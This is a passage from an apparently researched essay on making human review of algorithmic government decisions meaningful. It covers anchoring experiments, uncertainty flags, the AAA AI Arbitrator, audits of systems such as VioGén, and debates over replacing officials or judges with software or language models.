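| AI right: own judgment correct in both cases | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| AI wrong: own judgment correct | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| AI wrong: correct when confirming or changing its rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People who saw the AI's rating before judging did better than those who judged first when the rating was right, and worse when it was wrong. The last row is the most relevant to an agency because, for people who judged first, it gives their verdict after seeing the advice. The difference between the groups in that row could easily be due to chance.

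Those who judged first were much less accurate once they saw the wrong rating, but only 10 of the 74 adopted it, while 32 ended up at "medium", which counted as incorrect. The bad advice mostly made people unsure. An official with the same doubts might sensibly look for more evidence, but the participants couldn't ask for any.

In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, Agudo and colleagues removed the ambiguous witness statements. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for people who had already seen it.

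Other experiments are more encouraging about final decisions. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Green and Chen, in which participants predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Participants who made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's, and could then revise it, were more accurate than those who saw the algorithm's prediction first or not at all. In another experiment, by Buçinca and colleagues, people chose healthier substitutes for dishes. Those who decided before seeing the advice followed wrong advice less often, but still sometimes did.

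None of these participants were judges or officials with a queue of cases. Still, the results suggest that asking for a first judgment is worthwhile but may not be enough, because people can abandon a good judgment when they see bad advice. An agency could also ask officials to give a reason whenever they change their first view. The main drawback of asking for a first judgment is the time it takes, because officials have to read the evidence themselves, which is work that many systems are meant to save.

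### Warning about a prediction or withholding it

A system can also treat its uncertain predictions differently from the rest. Sargeant and colleagues compare selective friction, which shows an uncertain prediction with a yellow warning flag, and selective abstention, which withholds it. They measure uncertainty by a quantity called entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the model's estimated probability of an outcome, such as someone reoffending. H is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 50%. If an agency sets the threshold at 0.9, the system flags or withholds every prediction between about 32% and 68%.

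If the system abstained when it was uncertain, judges would have to decide more cases unaided for groups under-represented in the data, because predictions about these groups tend to be less certain. Abstaining also discards information, since an uncertain estimate of 35% still differs from one of 65%.

Friction keeps the estimate but has its own risk. Suppose the model rates a woman as low-risk and flags the prediction as uncertain. A judge who already thinks she is dangerous may treat the flag as permission to sentence her more harshly. Sargeant and colleagues consider this the most worrying outcome, because it could leave her worse off than if the judge had followed the model. They cite Angelova's study as evidence about lenders to support their doubts about overrides, but the study was about bail judges, so it supports their argument about reoffending better than their parallel argument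 about credit.

In *First Impressions* (2026), Sargeant and colleagues suggest that agencies consider recalibrating the model or setting different thresholds for different groups. They cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which showing a model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it, but also other research that found people struggle to interpret uncertainty. They warn that flags become less effective if they appear too often. Their comparison is a legal analysis of hypothetical cases, so it can't show how often judges would misuse a flag.

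Both approaches leave most predictions without a warning, and a confident prediction can be wrong. If claimants with two missed appointments and no recorded reason nearly always lose their benefit, a model may give a 95% probability that the woman who was in hospital will lose hers. It calculates that probability from its data, which don't include the hospital letter.

Withholding some advice may also change how people treat the rest. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions with help from an AI. One group was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help. It then gave them no advice on two decisions, which the researchers had picked at random. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. Among people who considered themselves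 knowledgeable about finance, those from whom the AI had withheld advice accepted this later advice 53% of the time, compared with 38% for those who had always received advice. Among the other participants, the rates were 68% and 73%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Judges probably resemble the participants who thought they were knowledgeable, so a system that advised them less often might influence them more. That would be an improvement only if the remaining advice was good, as it always was in the experiment.

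An agency can also exclude whole categories of cases from a system. The American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute resolution, considers its AI tool unsuitable for disputes with live witnesses or complex facts, according to Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026). Such an exclusion is cruder than an uncertainty threshold, but the parties can tell in advance whether it applies to them.

### Reasons for agreeing

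The Bernalillo County jail asks its officers to explain their decisions when they disagree with COMPAS, but not when they agree. Sargeant and colleagues propose recording the human's reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, along with the model's uncertainty and whether it triggered a warning. They think requiring reasons for both is probably the strongest safeguard against rubber-stamping, although researchers still need to find out which kinds of record improve decisions.

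If accepting and rejecting a recommendation require the same paperwork, an official no longer saves time by accepting. But she can still paste in a standard paragraph, as visa officials in Croydon did, and a language model could now write a slightly different one for each case. A specific question would be harder to answer without reading the file. For a missed appointment, the form could require her to state what reason the claimant gave and which document contains it. Somebody else could then check her answer against the file, even if it was "none given".

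### How much time each case gets

A target of 40 decisions in a seven-and-a-half-hour day leaves just over 11 minutes for each. Any first judgment, warning or written reason has to fit into that time. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues that organisational pressure, time limits and scarce resources affect how people carry out such tasks, and that most experiments on humans and AI leave these pressures out.

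Adding safeguards can reduce scrutiny. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in which staff in two of three departments stopped using AI advice because they found it too demanding. If an agency adds a reflection step but keeps the target of 40, officials will probably learn to get through the step quickly.

Giving every case more time is expensive, so agencies usually have to choose which cases get it. The visa managers in Croydon allowed more time for applications the tool rated red than for those it rated green, so the tool's own rating determined how closely a human checked its work. An agency could instead give more time to the decisions that would do the most harm if they were wrong, such as stopping the income of someone who can't work.

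### Who can change the tool

Officials can override a bad recommendation many times without getting anyone to correct the system that produces it. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed and observed workers who used a risk tool to screen reports of child abuse and neglect. The workers drew on information about families that the tool lacked, and felt pressure from their organisation over how they used the tool. They also saw a mismatch between its predictions and their aims, because it estimated longer-term risk while they were concerned with whether a child was safe now. Someone would have to change what the tool predicts to remove that mismatch, since a clearer display or a better explanation of the score would leave it in place.

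Workers have rarely had a say in how these tools are designed. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare System* (2020) found that only one of the studies it examined had consulted child-welfare workers about their needs and concerns. Consulting workers takes them away from their cases, and they may ask for a tool that suits their convenience or reflects their prejudices. The Scottish judges who helped design their sentencing database also kept the public from using it. Claimants would probably ask for different things, such as a field for recording why they missed an appointment.

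Consultation before launch also happens too early to catch many problems. An official who notices that the system ignores hospital letters needs to be able to tell someone with the authority and budget to fix it. Otherwise she can correct only the cases she handles herself.

### Letting the affected person answer

People can respond to a system's output before the decision or challenge it on appeal. The AAA has built the first option into its AI Arbitrator, which it launched in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone. Both parties must agree to use it. According to Mondaq's *International Arbitration*, the developers trained it on more than 1,500 past awards, with feedback from arbitrators and construction lawyers.

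After the parties submit their evidence, the AI Arbitrator summarises the case, and the parties can check the summary and comment on it. A human arbitrator then reads the summary and comments and confirms the structure for the AI's legal analysis, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026). The AI drafts an award, which the human revises if necessary and issues. The American Arbitration Association's launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), describes the parties as the first level of human oversight.

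This arrangement addresses one of the main dangers of summaries, because the people who know the facts can correct a summary before anyone relies on it. The human arbitrator also gets involved before the draft is finished. But the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* confirms that the parties never see the draft award. A builder can point out that the summary gives the wrong completion date, but not that the draft misreads the clause on delays. Nothing in the published descriptions of the process requires the arbitrator to record her own view of who should win before she reads the AI's.

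The AAA claims that cases in early testing finished 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the tool had not issued any awards by March 2026, so these figures didn't come from completed disputes. It is too early to say how often parties correct the summaries or how much human arbitrators change the drafts.

Construction companies usually have lawyers and can refuse to take part. An asylum applicant can't choose to have anyone other than the Home Office decide her claim, and she may need an interpreter to check a summary of her interview. Letting her reply would therefore cost more and delay the decision, but she also has more to lose from an unnoticed mistake.

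### Moral crumple zones

The AAA says that the human arbitrator is ultimately responsible for finding and correcting the AI's mistakes. This might be unfair, because the arbitrator could become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system fails, even though the operator had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the organisation behind it.

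One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to take over in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but years of automated flying had given them little practice at this. Blaming only the pilots leaves out the people who designed the aircraft and organised the training.

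The human arbitrator's position is better than this in some ways, because she has specialised training, no emergency to deal with, and the parties' comments in front of her. Whether she becomes a moral crumple zone depends largely on how much time she has. If the AAA's savings come from paying her for fewer hours, she may be answerable for an analysis she didn't have time to check.

An organisation may also need her signature for reasons unrelated to her judgment. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* quotes a commentator, Schmitz, who doubts that American courts would enforce an award that no human had signed off. The signature would have the same legal use however long she had spent on the draft.

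It would be fairer to match the human decision-maker's responsibility to her control than to remove it, because removing it would leave the losing party with nobody to hold to account. If she has the evidence and enough time, she should answer for errors that a careful reader would have found. The organisation should answer for errors that its software or deadlines made almost impossible to find.

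### One reassessment, worked through twice

Suppose an agency is reassessing the benefit of the disability claimant who missed two medical appointments because she was in hospital. The hospital's letter is in her file.

Under the nominal arrangement, the system finds two absences with no recorded reason and recommends stopping the woman's benefit. The official has three minutes and a summary that omits the letter, so she approves the recommendation, and the woman finds out when her payments stop.

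Under the better arrangement, the system can't recommend stopping a benefit until an official has recorded a view. When the woman misses the second appointment, the agency messages her to ask why, and she replies that she was in hospital. The official receives her reply with links to every document from around that time. The official opens the letter, checks that it covers both dates, and records that the woman had a good reason. The system then shows its recommendation to stop the benefit. The official has to give a reason whether she agrees or not. She continues the benefit, notes that the system had no record of the hospital stay, and reports the gap to the team that can change the software.

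The outcome could change at several points. If the woman is too ill to reply, the official may still find the letter through the links. If the hospital never sent a letter, the woman's reply gives the official a reason to telephone the ward. Even if the official finds nothing at first, she may go back to the file because she has to say what reason the woman gave. An official determined to finish early could still write "no good reason" without opening anything.

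Suppose the agency reassesses 10,000 people, and 2,000 of them face losing their benefit. The better arrangement takes 18 minutes per case instead of three, and an official's time costs £30 an hour. On these invented figures, the extra 15 minutes would cost £75,000 if the agency spent it on every case, but £15,000 if it spent it only on the people who face losing their benefit.

| | Possible stops only | All cases |
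|---|---|---|
| Cases with extra time | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Extra hours | 500 | 2,500 |
| Extra staff cost | £15,000 | £75,000 |

Deciding all 10,000 cases at three minutes each would take 500 hours, so even the cheaper option doubles the work. If 100 of the 2,000 people would have lost their benefit wrongly, and the extra time allowed officials to prevent 60 of these errors, each correction would cost £250. The agency would also have to count any new mistakes, such as accepting untrue excuses.

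The timing of the agency's question also matters. If the agency asks as soon as someone misses an appointment, the reply can arrive during the reassessment. If it instead waits until the decision is ready, then allows 14 days for a reply while still paying each person £100 a week, it would pay the 2,000 people £400,000 in total. That is far more than the cost of the officials' time, and most of it would go to people whose benefit was going to stop anyway.

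Reserving the extra minutes for possible stops also disadvantages some of the other 8,000 people. A man whose condition has worsened may be entitled to more money, but the system recommends continuing his benefit at the old rate. The official has three minutes, sees that the man isn't losing anything, and approves the recommendation.

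## How can an outsider tell whether the human's part is real?

The usual measure of human involvement is the override rate, the share of cases in which the decision-maker departs from the system's recommendation. It is easy to calculate because the software already records both the recommendation and the decision. A very low rate could mean that officials are rubber-stamping the advice, or that they read every file carefully and the advice is nearly always right.

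### Two offices with the same override rate

Suppose two benefits offices use the same system, and each decides 10,000 cases a year. Officials in both agree with the system 98% of the time, so each office overrides it 200 times a year. An auditor then prepares 50 files in which the recommendation is wrong and a document in the file proves it, like the disability claimant's hospital letter. She uses them in training, or slips them into the ordinary queue as shadow files whose decisions never take effect, so the test harms no claimant.

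| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 98% | 98% |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 35 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 6% |
| 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) | 56% to 81% | 2% to 16% |

The intervals are far apart, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. But 50 files are too few to rank offices that perform similarly. An office that caught 30 would have an interval of 46% to 72%, which overlaps heavily with office A's. The calculation also assumes that each file is independent of the others. If five officials handled ten files each, one careless person could account for ten misses, and the intervals would need to be wider.

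The test also helps to interpret the 200 real overrides. Suppose the advice is wrong in 250 of the 10,000 real cases, and officials catch real errors as often as planted ones. Office A corrects 175 errors and overrides 25 correct recommendations, which leaves 100 wrong decisions. Office B corrects 15 errors and overrides 185 correct recommendations, which leaves 420, more than the 250 there would be if nobody reviewed the advice.

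That calculation depends on the planted errors being about as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to arrange. The auditor can plant only mistakes that she thinks of and that the file can reveal. She also has to mix in correct recommendations, or an office that rejected everything would score 50 out of 50. It helps if a few experienced officials decide the same files without advice. If they get only 38 right, office A's 35 is close to the best anyone could expect.

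Staff can game the test by warning each other about suspicious files, and managers can ask to hold it in a quiet week. The agency has to cooperate, but someone outside it should choose the files and the dates. A technical fault in Allegheny County's child-protection tool accidentally created a version of this test, with the advantage that nobody knew it was happening.

### Spain's 95%

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man reported for violence against his partner or former partner will attack her again. An officer fills in a form about the violence, the man and the woman. The software adds up the weighted answers, and the total determines a risk level and the minimum protection she receives.

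*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), which the Spanish auditing organisation Eticas carried out with a foundation for survivors, reports that officers left the automatic level unchanged in 95% of cases. Eticas inferred that officers were "delegating their agency onto the system". The system's designers give the same figure in *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, but treat it as a sign that officers agree with the result. Both publications took the figure from a 2014 study by Zurita, and it is consistent with either interpretation.

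The form makes the rate harder to interpret. According to the designers, the software summarises the answers and asks whether the officer agrees. An officer who disagrees has to choose another level and give reasons, so agreeing is less work. Eticas adds that officers could only raise the level. If so, the officers who "agreed" would include some who thought the level was too high but couldn't lower it.

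Officers could evidently lower the software's risk rating at one time. del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which the software rated a woman's risk as low and Civil Guard officers changed it to "not appreciated", the lowest level, without making further inquiries. In 2020 Spain's National High Court held the Interior Ministry liable for failing to protect her adequately. If independent judgment were measured by override rate, the officers' change would count as an example of it.

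The figure is also old. Officials gave the New York Times roughly the same figure for an investigation that The Star reprinted as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), but they may have been repeating the 2014 study. The system has since changed a good deal. Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), in effect since June 2025, abolished the "not appreciated" risk level. It lets officers use signs that the form doesn't capture to raise a risk level, but not to lower it. The ministry also plans to add questions on matters such as attempted strangulation and threats to kill the children, according to El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026). Borraz's *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (2026) reports that a caretaker government was still preparing the new protocol, which its successor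 will have to introduce.

A university team is now checking whether the existing questions still predict violence. Its director told El Español (*VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas*, 2026) that the ministry's "red line" is that an algorithm can't decide alone. A new acceptance rate wouldn't show whether officers follow that rule.

The New York Times also found that 55 of 98 murdered women whose cases had been through a judicial review had been rated at negligible or low risk. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that about 85% of women with active cases had ratings that low, so the murdered women had low ratings less often than women in the system generally. The 55 ratings therefore don't prove that officers trusted bad scores. To judge the officers' part, someone would have to go through the 55 files and count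 those with a warning sign that the form had missed and the officer could have seen.

### Poland's three profiles

Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles between 2014 and 2019. According to GISWatch, a clerk interviewed each person at a computer, the software gave each answer 0 to 8 points, and the result determined what help the person could apply for. HIIG, a German internet research institute, reports that 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third were less likely to get help.

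One question, with 22 fixed answers, was about the person's main obstacle to returning to work. A clerk who thought someone belonged in another profile could, in principle, have recorded a different obstacle. The software would then have produced the profile she wanted, with no override on record. American judges did something similar under the sentencing guidelines by finding that cases involved smaller quantities of drugs. The override rate can therefore be low whether people have a lot of influence or none.

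Staff opinions of a tool can't replace the missing information. In the government's own evaluation, cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Clerks who thought the tool useless may have worked around it, or followed it because arguing wasn't worth the trouble. *How Context Matters*, a mixed-methods study of the Polish system, found that clerks' oversight depended on policy, their organisation, their professional standing and the technology. Two job centres could easily have had the same override rate for different reasons.

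### Taking the advice away

If officials decide some cases without advice, as the judge did in the Dane County bail trial, an auditor can see how much the advice changes their decisions. Suppose that officials in office A would reach the recommended outcome on their own in 96% of cases, and those in office B in 80%, but that both agree with the recommendation 98% of the time once they see it. The advice then changes office B's decisions far more.

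As in that trial, this measures how much the advice influences office B's officials, not how carefully they scrutinize it, since the advice may be correcting them or misleading them. The comparison can also be unreliable, because officials who have used a tool for years can often guess its output, and an agency can leave its hardest cases out of the trial.

A control group requires someone with authority over the caseload to withhold the advice, and sometimes that would be wrong. Eticas cites researchers who consider a control group for VioGén impossible for legal, ethical and social reasons. An agency could instead give the same closed files to two groups of officials and show the advice to only one group. The officials should be the agency's own staff, because *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) found significant gains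 from algorithmic support among participants the researchers had specifically targeted, who included professional users of such a tool, but not among a crowdsourced group.

### What the records can reveal

The time spent on a case can show that an official didn't scrutinize it, but can't prove that she did. A 12,000-word interview transcript takes about 50 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so an official who decides in four minutes hasn't read it all. She may not have needed to, if one document settled the claim. It is stronger evidence of poor scrutiny if her decisions take four minutes whether the file has three pages or sixty. The agency keeps logs of these times, and a regulator or court can ask for them. However, an official can inflate her recorded time by leaving a file open over lunch, and a record of which documents she opened is only slightly harder to fake.

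Logs also let an outsider compare busy days with quiet ones. Eticas cites a 2020 paper suggesting that Spanish officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their workload. If an office's catch rate falls sharply whenever the queue doubles, the problem is probably staffing more than attitude.

Researchers can compare officials' override rates without reading the case files, provided the office assigns cases more or less at random. If the average override rate is 2%, an official who decides 500 cases should make about ten overrides, and chance alone would put most officials between 4 and 16. If some make 40 and others none, the outcome depends on which official gets the case. This shows human influence, but it could come from prejudice as easily as from careful reading. Uniform rates are also ambiguous, because officials may all be equally careful or equally hasty,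 and a manager can produce uniformity by setting a quota.

Written reasons come closest to showing what the human added. The auditor looks in them for relevant facts that are missing from the system's data. Spain's 2025 instruction in effect makes such facts the only ground for raising a risk level. Counting only the facts mentioned in the reasons would be unfair to an office whose files contain nothing unusual, so the auditor should read the files first. If she finds a relevant fact missing from the system's data in 40 of 200 files, she can count how many of those 40 times the official's reasons mention it.

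A language model can now write such reasons too, so talking to officials the next day about a few of their decisions is a decent precaution. An ombudsman or audit office could run this test on a sample, and a claimant's lawyer can run it on one case.

### Appeals and observation

Courts and tribunals already produce appeal results at no extra cost to an auditor, but these results reveal only mistakes that someone noticed and had the means to contest. An agency can also improve its figures by conceding strong appeals before the hearing or making appeals harder to bring. Poland's job-seekers had no ordinary way to appeal against their profile, and Fundacja Panoptykon, a digital rights group that studied figures from 100 labour offices, recommended that they be given one. Still, a single judgment can reveal what statistics miss. The Spanish court, for example, found that officers had lowered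 a rating without asking any further questions.

Observers can learn why staff make the decisions that appear in the records. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, used ethnography to study pretrial officers in the United States, and classified their overrides by the personal, professional and organisational pressures behind them. In a database, an override to please a supervisor looks the same as one prompted by something the defendant said. Observation is slow, covers few offices and needs permission, and staff may behave better while someone is watching. But they find it hard to keep that up for weeks, and a trainee who sits beside them will probably hear how the job is really done.

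### When the evidence disappears earlier

All these tests focus on the person who decides, but on the social-process view, much of the decision has been made by then. In Spain, the judge and prosecutor receive the VioGén result and the list of risk indicators with the police report. AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* describes a separate questionnaire whose result reaches judges in every case, so they have to weigh their own opinion against an assessment from the police and the algorithm. An auditor who tested only the judge would miss how an officer chose the answers.

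One way to check is to follow a fact through the whole process. Suppose an auditor submits 50 invented claims, each with a hospital letter that excuses a missed appointment. Staff scan 45 of the letters correctly, the software's summaries mention 20, and officials act on 18. The officials acted on 90% of the letters they were told about, but only 36% of those submitted. Most of the losses occurred in the summaries, so retraining the officials would make almost no difference.

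Even this misses people who never enter the process, such as those who give up on the form. It is also better at catching missing documents than changes in meaning, because an auditor has to read carefully to notice that "I didn't do that" has become "no recollection".

### A fair test at moderate cost

The combination proposed here is inferred from the strengths and gaps of the separate tests, not from a trial. An office that decides 10,000 cases a year could use planted errors to test its officials and invented claims to test the earlier steps. An outside reader would also decide 200 closed cases again, first without seeing the recommendation and then with the official's reasons and the access logs. A week of observation would help explain the results.

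| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Preparing 50 planted errors and 50 invented claims, at an hour each | 100 |
| Officials deciding these and 150 ordinary test files, at 15 minutes each | 62.5 |
| Deciding 200 closed cases again, at 30 minutes each | 100 |
| One week of observation | 37.5 |
| Total | 300 |

At £30 an hour, this would cost £9,000, or 90p for each case the office decides in a year. A randomised trial would show more about the effect of the advice, but is probably worth the effort only for a system that many offices share. Override rates and appeal results are free and can help an auditor choose which offices to visit.

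The harder problem is access. Eticas approached the Spanish ministry in 2018 and later offered to audit VioGén from the inside, confidentially and for free, but that audit never took place. Eticas had to rely on court records of murdered women and on interviews with survivors and lawyers. It also noted that people who had helped develop VioGén had written most of the studies of it. An agency's contract for a system, or the law that permits it, could guarantee an independent auditor access from the start.

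Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that most research shows people cannot reliably do the oversight the policies expect. He would put the burden on agencies even earlier, making them publish evidence that their form of oversight works, and win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. Planted errors could supply some of that evidence during a pilot, but officials in a pilot are new to the tool and know that others are judging it. Three years later, they may check less carefully after seeing thousands of correct recommendations, so the auditor should repeat the test then, without telling them which week.

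## When would full automation, or none, be better than a partnership?

If an agency finds an office like the invented office B, where officials' overrides added more errors than they corrected, it could try to repair the partnership or end it. Removing the officials would prevent 170 errors a year and save their salaries. The agency could instead withdraw the system and let the officials decide alone, which might be better or worse than the other two options.

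### No general right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that people have no general right to a human decision-maker. He considers four possible grounds for such a right and concludes that none justifies it: humans might decide more accurately; people might have an interest in taking part and exchanging reasons; a machine might be unable to reason properly or treat someone as an individual; and automated decisions might harm people outside the case.

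The argument from accuracy fails wherever the machine is more accurate, as the algorithm was in Angelova's study of bail judges. The interest in taking part is a good reason to let the disability claimant send in her hospital letter, but less clearly a reason to require that a human read it. Huq also describes how Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure in 2018 and replaced a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes with human decisions, which had a far lower hit rate.

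Huq's most troubling example points the other way. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one person took the trouble to check. But that person got involved after the machine had produced its result. People also design the machine, so Huq thinks the debate is really about when humans should be involved.

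Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% chance of missing court do miss it. A model that gave every defendant the average risk would be well calibrated but useless, so courts would have to ask for more than calibration in this sense. They would also need a way to handle missing facts, since a model can be perfectly calibrated for people with two unexplained absences and still be wrong about the disability claimant.

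### An automated state

Some administrative lawyers argue that existing American law would allow agencies to decide most cases by software. Administrative law exists largely to keep officials within the powers the legislature gave them. Thousands of officials can depart from the statute or favour their own interests, whereas software applies whatever its designers specified. The law also requires agencies to give reasons, but an inspector who fines a company for storing food too warm only has to show that her thermometer is accurate, not explain how it works. On this argument, an agency could similarly describe its algorithm in general terms and show that it performs at least as well as the officials did.

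The comparison with a thermometer works only if people agree on how to check the instrument. An agency can check whether software calculates a pension correctly. But if the software decides who is too disabled to work, the agency has to check the results against decisions by officials or tribunals, which may be the same decisions the software was meant to improve on. Software can also repeat the same error consistently, as Robodebt did.

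Supporters of the automated state concede that it could lack empathy, and want agencies to let people talk to a human who acknowledges their situation. That could comfort people, but a listener who cannot change the result would not pass the working test for meaningful involvement.

### Language models and judges on the same case

Huq thought machine decisions were feasible only where agencies made many similar decisions and had enough past data to make predictions, which excluded most trials. Language models have weakened that limit because they can respond to a single unusual case.

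Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o an appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal was based on a real war crimes case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). The experiment had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or didn't. A judge who cared only about precedent would uphold the decision when it followed precedent and overturn it when it didn't, whether or not the defendant was sympathetic.

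GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, much as law students did in the same experiment. The judges responded to sympathy but not to precedent. Posner and Saran reworded their instructions to make the model behave more like a judge, with little success. They call the model a formalist, meaning that it applies legal rules strictly and ignores everything else.

A second comparison used a case about a car accident. For *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide the case, varying which result the law favoured, which party was more sympathetic, and whether the judge had to apply a rule or a standard. The rule was to use the law of the place where the accident happened, and the standard was to use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Researchers later gave the case to newer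 models, including GPT-5. According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026), the University of Chicago Law School's report of a lecture by Posner, the models applied the law consistently and without mistakes.

| | War crimes appeal | Car accident |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | 31 | 61 |
| Effect of the law on judges | Weaker than sympathy | At best weak evidence of one |
| Effect of sympathy on judges | Some | No evidence of one |
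| Language models | Followed precedent, not sympathy | Followed the law every time |

The two experiments produced conflicting results about sympathy, so they don't support a simple contrast between sympathetic judges and unsympathetic machines. Both were small, with about eight judges for each version of the case. But judges departed from the law in both. In the 2021 version of *Law Matters–Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann report that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages.

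The researchers counted a judge as "following the law" if she reached the result they thought the law required. That is a fair measure for the older rule, which depends on where an accident happened, but less so for the "most significant relationship" standard. That standard leaves the judge to decide what is significant, so a judge who reached a different result may have been using her discretion. In fact, *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) reports that many judges who were supposed to apply the standard seem to have used the older rule instead.

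Posner said in his lecture that the models' resemblance to law students might count against them, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" A litigant who faces a three-year wait over a €500 claim might reasonably say yes.

Language models aren't always formalist. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) tested them as simulated jurors in controversial criminal cases. The jurors' early impressions tended to persist, emotional statements by defendants could help or backfire, and ideology or affinity with the defendant drove some decisions. Some of this variety was by design, because the researchers had given the models juror profiles. Still, the results suggest that formalism depends on the task and the instructions, which someone has to choose.

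### Conforming to a rule and complying with it

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher John Tasioulas examines whether replacing appeal judges with AI could improve the rule of law. He deliberately favours AI by setting aside mercy and democracy and considering only formal requirements, especially congruence, the legal theorist Lon Fuller's term for officials deciding cases by the laws the public has been told about. Judges fall short of this when they are biased, tired or corrupt.

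Tasioulas describes three supporters of AI in legal decisions. Cass Sunstein emphasises that algorithms can remove noise, such as a judge being harsher after his football team loses. Richard Susskind thinks it is a fallacy to assume that a machine must copy how judges reason to match their results. Eugene Volokh proposes a test in which a panel of expert lawyers reads opinions by a machine and by human judges. If the panel finds the machine's opinions at least as persuasive, he would in principle let it decide cases.

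Tasioulas responds that a system can produce the results a rule requires (conforming to the rule) without being guided by it (complying with the rule). He doubts that a neural network follows legal rules at all, because its internal parts don't correspond to the rules and principles a lawyer would consider.

The difference between conforming to a rule and complying with it matters most when circumstances change. Suppose a rule lets claimants keep their benefit after missing an appointment if they had a good reason, and a system has learned from thousands of cases that those with a hospital letter keep it and those without one lose it. The system's results conform to the rule. If hospitals then replace letters with electronic records, the system may start refusing people who were in hospital. An official who complies with the rule knows that the letter was only evidence of a good reason.

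Some evidence also weighs against relying on Volokh's test. For *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), human annotators scored 60 pieces of legal reasoning that models had written about European Court of Human Rights cases. The comprehensiveness of the reasoning had almost no correlation with whether the model predicted the outcome correctly (r = 0.08). Comprehensive reasoning isn't necessarily persuasive, but it would probably influence a panel of lawyers. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues, more fundamentally, that a legitimate act of interpretation requires more than words on a page, and that supporters of language models haven't explained what else it requires.

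Volokh could fairly reply that human judges don't reliably follow rules either. If a judge understands a cap on damages but ignores it, his understanding doesn't help the litigant who loses as a result.

### Tools that oversight can't rescue

Ben Green rejects both full automation and a complete ban on algorithms, but his argument would keep software out of many decisions that now have a human in the loop. Of the 41 oversight policies Green surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made solely by automation, which leaves an agency free to adopt a controversial tool if a human makes the final decision. He thinks such policies fail to protect people and also do harm, because the human's presence makes a faulty tool look acceptable and lets the agency and the company that sold it blame the official when something goes wrong.

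Green wants agencies to publish evidence about both the tool and its human oversight before adopting the tool. Under this proposal, an agency shouldn't use a tool that violates fundamental rights, suits the decision badly or can't be trusted, even with human oversight. If the tool passes these tests, the agency must still show that it improves human decisions.

A related argument is that someone must decide which facts a tool may use before it reaches a courtroom, rather than rely on judges to allow for them. In Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court treated doubts about COMPAS as something a careful judge could allow for. But the full COMPAS assessment covers matters such as whether the offender's parents separated. A judge who thinks it unfair to hold this against him can ignore the score, but she can't subtract the part that came from the separation. The objection would remain even if children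 of separated parents did reoffend more often, because he had no say in whether his parents separated.

Green's proposal holds new tools to a standard that existing human decisions never had to meet. Officials who reject disability claims unaided don't have to publish evidence that they do it well. Vincent Chiao similarly argues that people should compare AI in sentencing with current practice rather than with an ideal. A chapter in *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* accepts that an incremental improvement can be worthwhile, but argues that nobody can identify one without knowing the ideal. Public approval also carries a risk, because most voters will never claim the benefit and may like a tool because it rejects claims.

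### The faults of both

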